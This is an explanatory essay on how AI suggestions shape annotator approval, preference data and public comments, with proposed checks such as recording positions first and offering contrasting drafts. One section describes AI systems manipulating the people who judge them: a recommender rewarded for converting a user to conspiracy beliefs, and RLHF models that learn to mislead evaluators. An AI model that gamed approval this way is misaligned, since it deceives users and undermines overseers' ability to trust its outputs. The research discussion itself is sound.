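Annotators with no view do little damage to preference data if they choose at random. Suppose 70% of annotators have a view about two answers, and 40% of those prefer A. The remaining 30% have no view and split evenly. A then gets 43% of the choices, so B still wins, but by less than it should. If the software suggests A and everyone without a view accepts the suggestion, A gets 58% and wins, even though the annotators with a view chose the same way as before.

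Approval is a much worse guide than unprompted choice when many annotators don't care. Their unprompted answers are noise that averages out, but when a model proposes the answer, their approvals count as extra votes for the model. Randomising the suggestion would turn those votes back into noise, but it wouldn't reveal what the annotators would have thought if they had considered the question properly.

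### When models shape the people who judge them

A model trained on these votes may then write the drafts and suggestions that the next group of people approve. Their approvals could train its successor, and so on. The evidence for such a feedback loop is good for some steps and poor for others:

| Step in the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A model's suggestions change annotators' choices | Experiments with suggested labels |
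| A shared lean in the choices enters the reward model | Follows from the Bradley–Terry formula |
| Training makes the model lean further | Proved for idealised training; supported by tests of best-of-N selection |
| The model changes what its users think | Experiments, mostly with deliberately biased assistants or short conversations |
| Those changed views alter the data that train the next model | Conjecture, with some early evidence from chat records |

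In theory, training on approval can reward a system for changing the people who approve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a recommender system shows him one anyway, he rates it −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. A system trained to maximise his ratings over three or more steps does best by converting him, even though he would have refused at the start.

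Bob is in much the same position as Beth, the philosophy professor whose dean had her brainwashed. He endorses every video he now sees. Retraining the system on his current preferences wouldn't necessarily help him, because he would sincerely ask for more videos like these.

In ordinary RLHF, annotators judge an answer after reading it. Carroll and colleagues point out that training can then favour whatever persuades annotators to pick the answer, including flattery, an air of authority or leaving things out. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found experimental support for this in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF". They trained models on human approval of answers to difficult questions. After training, people who had a few minutes to check the models' answers approved more of them, but the answers were no more likely to be correct.

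Approval of AI drafts has a similar weakness. When Röttger and colleagues selected drafts that made writers seem less extreme, writers liked them less. A company that trained its next assistant on which drafts people accept would train it away from the more faithful drafts. No one has shown that a company has done this with political writing.

The company has no obvious alternative to train on. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, such as satisfying the person's original preferences or the ones they would have had without the AI. Each objective either rewards some kind of undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many cases the system should do nothing. Their deliberately simple examples show what training could reward, but don't measure how often real systems learn to influence people.

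#### Counting the same opinion twice

A loop could also form without any persuasion. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model a group of people who each estimate a quantity and share their estimate with an AI system, which combines the estimates and reports the result to everyone. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier estimates. They become more confident, the system learns from their new confidence, and everyone counts the same evidence again.

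Whether this leads people to a false belief depends on how many people there are (n), how much the system trusts each person (λ₁), and how much each person trusts the system (λ₂). Everyone eventually reaches the truth if n × λ₁ × λ₂ is at most 1, but if it is more than 1, they converge on a false answer and grow ever surer of it. With 100 people, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough to cross that threshold, where 1 means trusting someone else's stated belief as much as one's own. In practice, trust usually falls as a group gets larger, and people can check facts elsewhere, so the result doesn't mean every popular chatbot is past the threshold.

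Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations collected over a year from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT. They measured the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages, and whether the trend changed when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three switches they could study.

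The other results are more mixed. Over the whole year, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed towards a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant. The records also cover only what people typed into a chatbot, so they don't show what people believed. People may have raised a narrower range of moral questions because they had found other uses for the chatbot. The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

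They suggest that AI companies run randomised experiments on their own chatbots over longer periods. Outside researchers could do something similar with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for only some users. Either design could show whether a model changes what people later say. To show whether that influence reaches the next model, someone would also have to trace those people's words and approvals into its training, and at present only the companies have the records to do that.

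## Which checks show that approved text reflects a person's view?

Clicking to approve a text is weak evidence that it reflects the person's view, but requiring everyone to write unaided would exclude some people and be hard to enforce. General warnings about AI made no reliable difference in experiments, and obstacles to copying reduced AI use but didn't end it. Several other checks take more effort than clicking but less than writing an essay, though researchers have tested some much more thoroughly than others.

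### Recording a position before the draft appears

Before the night-shift resident opens an AI tool, the traffic board could use its online form to ask her how much she supports the parking ban, from 0 to 100, and what she would accept instead. This takes about a minute and gives the board answers to compare with the finished comment. If she answered "permits" and the comment rejects any limit on parking, the form can show her the conflict.

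Researchers who study advice use a similar arrangement. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the usual three stages, in which a person makes a judgement, sees the AI's advice and then makes a final judgement. Suppose someone rates a proposal 55, reads an AI draft that suggests a rating of 70, and then rates the proposal 61. They have moved 6 of the 15 points towards the draft, or 40% of the way. Without the first rating, nobody would know that they had moved.

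Committing to a judgement first also seems to protect people from bad advice. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned trainee teachers in China to judge classroom problems either before or after seeing AI advice. When the advice was misleading, those who judged first got 53.5% of their final answers right, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. When the advice was good, the groups did about equally well (65.2% and 66.2%).

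In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged whether defendants were guilty. Those who began by confirming or changing a wrong AI assessment gave less accurate verdicts than those who judged before seeing the assessment. The comparison therefore shows how much a wrong assessment can mislead people, but not whether judging first helps them resist it.

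People can also hold on to their first judgement too firmly. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of dogs with an AI that was more accurate than they were. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's changed only 70 of 10,560 judgements afterwards, or 5% of those where they had disagreed with it. They took no longer overall.

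The researchers could mark the answers to all of these tasks as right or wrong, unlike an opinion about parking. The resident might type 20 in a hurry and then dismiss a good argument in the draft because she has already committed to that answer. The form should therefore let her change her answer, and should save both versions.

Recording their position first doesn't make people edit more carefully. The writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues had all set out their views beforehand but still left most of the AI paragraphs unchanged. So another person, or software, has to compare the text with the recorded position for them.

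The check is easiest to run with annotators, who can click on an answer before the software shows them the model's choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu also suggests having annotators state their criteria before they choose.

### Offering drafts that take different positions

A recorded position can't show whether the resident would have approved almost any draft. To test this, the form could present several drafts in random order, each with the question "Would you send this as your view?" The drafts should be equally long and well written, so that she isn't just choosing the best prose.

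Suppose a person rates a proposal 55 out of 100 and then sees three drafts, one at a time. A panel of test readers has already judged that the drafts convey ratings of 40, 55 and 70.

If the person approves only the middle draft, their approval matches their rating, and they can evidently tell when a text is 15 points too cool or too warm. The board can take that draft as a fair statement of how strongly they feel. The draft could still leave out their main reason, especially if the other two drafts do too.

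If the person approves all three, the board learns little. They may have skimmed the drafts, they may agree with most things they are shown, or they may hold a loose view that fits anything from 40 to 70. Adding a draft that reads as 5 would help, because someone with a loose view should reject it. In any case, the board should rely on the 55 they gave rather than the position of the draft they sent.

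If the person approves only the first draft they see, the order of the drafts may have decided the result. They may have stopped looking once they found something acceptable, or the first draft may have influenced how they read the others. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect among 278 people who judged products from customer reviews and AI summaries of those reviews. Whichever they read first anchored their opinion, and only the customer reviews could shift it afterwards. If the approved draft reads as 40 or 70, the approval also conflicts with the person's rating, and the form should ask them which is right.

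If someone approves the middle draft when it comes first, the board can't tell from that person's answers alone whether the order or the content mattered. Showing the drafts in random order solves this for a group. Suppose everyone in the group rated the proposal 55 and sees drafts at 40, 55 and 70. Of these people, 70% approve only the draft at 55, wherever it appears, and 30% approve only whichever draft comes first. Each draft comes first a third of the time, so 10% of the group approve the draft at 40, 10% the one at 70, and 80% the one at 55. The board can multiply the 10% by three to estimate how many people approved a draft just because it came first.

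The drafts should also differ in their conditions, with one accepting permits and another rejecting them. A difference like that is easier to notice than a 15-point difference in intensity, and it matters more to the board.

No one seems to have tested this check on people approving their own comments. Röttger's reranking program also compared several drafts, but it showed the writers only the one it chose.

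Three 150-word drafts take about two minutes to read, and longer in a second language or with a screen reader. A campaign that sends one letter to 20,000 people could easily pay a panel to rate three versions of it. For individually drafted comments, software would have to estimate how readers would perceive each draft. One of Röttger's prediction models was off by 9.3 points on average, too inaccurate for drafts only 15 points apart.

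#### Questions about what a draft assumes

A quicker alternative is to ask the resident about the draft's assumptions, for example, "This draft assumes that you oppose any limit on street parking. Is that right?" *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea with 214 people doing writing tasks with AI. Before reviewing the AI's draft, some answered questions about the assumptions behind its plan, some considered what would happen if a step in the plan changed, some did both, and some did neither.

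The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, without increasing mental effort. Combining them with the what-if questions was no better and may have been worse, so an institution shouldn't expect every extra check to help. People thought the what-if questions were more useful, which is a reason to measure how well a check works instead of asking users whether they like it. The study used workplace tasks, so a question about someone's own opinion might work differently.

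### Restating the comment without seeing it

After the resident approves a draft, the form could hide it and show the question "What did you ask the board to do, and why?" If she never read the draft, she would have to guess. If she mentions permits and the draft doesn't, she and the board will have found a condition that the draft left out.

The text has to be out of sight during the check. Otherwise people can describe what is in front of them, as some of Wu's participants did after their choice was swapped. Others gave reasons that fitted their real choice. Hiding the text might bring out more memory of that choice, but nobody seems to have tested this with AI drafts.

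Asking people to restate a text is safer than asking them to defend it. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) secretly altered people's answers to political questions and found that their attitudes moved towards the false answers. The researchers wrote in Scientific American that the shifts were larger when people had to give an argument for the altered answer. If an official asks the resident to justify a sentence that the AI got wrong, she may come to believe it.

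Failing to restate a comment doesn't prove that someone disagrees with it. People forget the details of texts they wrote themselves, so the board should check only whether the restatement matches the comment's main position, reasons and any conditions. Requiring a typed answer would be hard on slow typists, second-language writers and people with memory problems. They could answer aloud or in another language, or say whether each of a few short statements matches their comment, as long as some of the statements don't match.

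The form could also ask how sure people are of each main claim. Low confidence could point to an error someone let through, as in the Argentine survey by Rieznik and colleagues, though many people are unsure about things they really did say.

### Asking again later without AI

If a draft changes a person's opinion, they can pass all of these checks except comparison with a record of their earlier position, because they now agree with the draft. Asking them again later, without an AI tool, can show whether the new view lasts.

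It is hard to say how long to wait, but two weeks seems a sensible minimum. *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses* found that changes caused by altered answers were still present after about a week, especially among people who had been free to justify the answers at length. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* studied choices between faces and found no remaining difference in ratings after two weeks, but changes in opinions about taxes may fade at a different rate. Some changes last much longer, as in the experiment on conspiracy beliefs.

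The board also needs a comparison group, because many people change their answers without AI. Suppose the board asks again, and 35% of residents who wrote unaided switch sides, compared with 45% of those who used an assistant. If the groups were otherwise alike, only the extra 10 percentage points would be due to the assistant. The board couldn't tell which residents switched because of the assistant, and some of them may have had good reasons to change their minds.

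In Yan's experiment, 30 of the 240 trainee teachers didn't complete a follow-up test about two weeks later. Members of the public would probably be much harder to reach, and the board may have to vote before the retest. A retest is therefore more useful for evaluating a drafting tool than for judging one person's comment.

### Keeping the prompt, the draft and the edits

If the resident's notes say "permits would be fine" and the final comment rejects permits, a record of the drafting process would show where the condition disappeared. Readers could discover the condition missing from the "Religious Adherence" values card only because the researchers had published the whole interview. A record can also show that a person asked for a grammar check and got a different argument.

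Records are more reliable than asking people what they wrote, because people misremember which work they did with AI. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found this in a study that asked participants a week later which ideas and sentences were their own and which had involved AI.

Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, built an editor that keeps such a record. When a writer asks for help, the editor shows a suggestion of at most one sentence in grey. If the writer accepts it, it turns black like the rest, and the editor logs the acceptance. The 176 participants took roughly 30% of their AI-assisted texts from suggestions. Their sense of ownership of these texts was about one point lower on a seven-point scale than for an email they had written alone.

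The experiment can't show whether the grey marking made anyone more careful, because everyone who used the assistant saw it. The marking also disappears on acceptance, so the reader never sees it. Another result was that people felt more ownership of the text when the AI imitated their style, even though they accepted more AI text. A board that asked only "Does this feel like yours?" could therefore get a more positive answer about a text with more AI writing in it. *Timing Matters* (2025) found that people also gave themselves more credit for their ideas if they had thought alone before using AI.

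A log shows that someone pressed a key to accept a sentence, not that they read it, and it misses text they copied by hand from another device. It can also expose private information. The resident might tell a chatbot about her health, her landlord or her immigration status while working out what to say, and her employer could read all of it if the log were in a public docket. She should be able to keep the log herself and show it only if a dispute arises. Organisations that run campaigns have a weaker claim to privacy for the prompts they used to write letters for thousands of other people.

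### Contacting a sample of the named people

The checks so far work only if the named person is the one responding. They can't reveal falsely attributed text, because whoever made up the comment could also make up a rating, approve the middle draft and write the restatement. The institution has to contact the named people to find out whether the comments are theirs.

A board checking a comment should, where it can, contact the person using a phone number or postal address from a source other than the comment, since whoever invented the comment may also control the email address on it. The caller should first ask whether the person sent a comment and what they want the board to do, and only then read the comment aloud. The person might deny sending anything, or they might remember pressing a button but disagree with what the comment says.

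A small sample is enough if people answer. If the board picks 60 commenters at random, reaches all of them, and every one confirms their comment, then probably fewer than 5% of all the comments are false. (If 5% were false, the chance of finding none in 60 would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or just under 5%.)

But many people won't answer. Suppose the board writes to 200 people, 120 reply, and 6 of them deny sending a comment. That is 5% of the replies, but none or all of the other 80 might also deny it, so the share among all 200 is somewhere between 3% and 43%. The board would learn more by trying those 80 people again than by writing to 200 new ones. The South Coast air district's main problem was also too few replies.

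An unexpected call from a regulator can feel like an investigation and might put people off commenting again. Calling only people on one side, or only those whose English seems too good, would be unfair. The board should select people at random, tell everyone in advance that it may contact them, and give people who have reason to hide their identity another way to confirm their comments.

### Is it enough to disclose AI use?

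Voluntary labels disclosing AI use may be missing from the texts where readers most want them. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, asked 727 people about imaginary cases of AI-assisted writing. Those who took the reader's position considered disclosure more necessary than those who took the writer's. When the writer let the AI take the lead, that made readers think disclosure more necessary but made writers think it less necessary.

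Even a truthful label doesn't show whether a text states the person's view accurately. "Written with AI" would appear both on the comment that a chatbot wrote faithfully from the resident's notes and on the campaign letter that misstates her view. Readers couldn't correct for the AI's influence either, because they wouldn't know which way it had shifted the text. AI drafts made Röttger's writers seem more extreme, while heavy chatbot users in the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues more often wrote essays that took no side. A reader who sees the label on a lukewarm comment can't tell whether the writer has a lukewarm view or the AI weakened a stronger one.

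Labels also put honest writers at a disadvantage. Fang and colleagues cite several studies in which readers trusted or valued a text less once they believed AI had helped with it. A second-language speaker who admits to using a chatbot may lose credibility even when the comment accurately represents her view, while a neighbour who hides it loses none. Disclosure is more useful when it leads to a further question, such as what the person typed before the AI wrote anything.

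### Choosing a check for each purpose

The best check depends on whether an institution wants a commitment, a measurement of opinion or information. The traffic board can learn about hospital shifts without testing every resident's memory, and a landlord who wants a tenant's commitment doesn't need three versions of the lease.

| Purpose | Most useful checks | What they can't settle |
|---|---|---|
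| Commitment | Confirm the signer's identity, ask about the main terms with the text hidden, and keep the exact version they approved | Whether the signer privately agrees with it |
| Measurement | Record a position first, offer contrasting drafts, and contact or retest a random sample | What people who didn't respond think |
| Information | Ask what the person knows first-hand before any drafting, and keep their notes with the text | Whether the facts are true, which someone must check separately |
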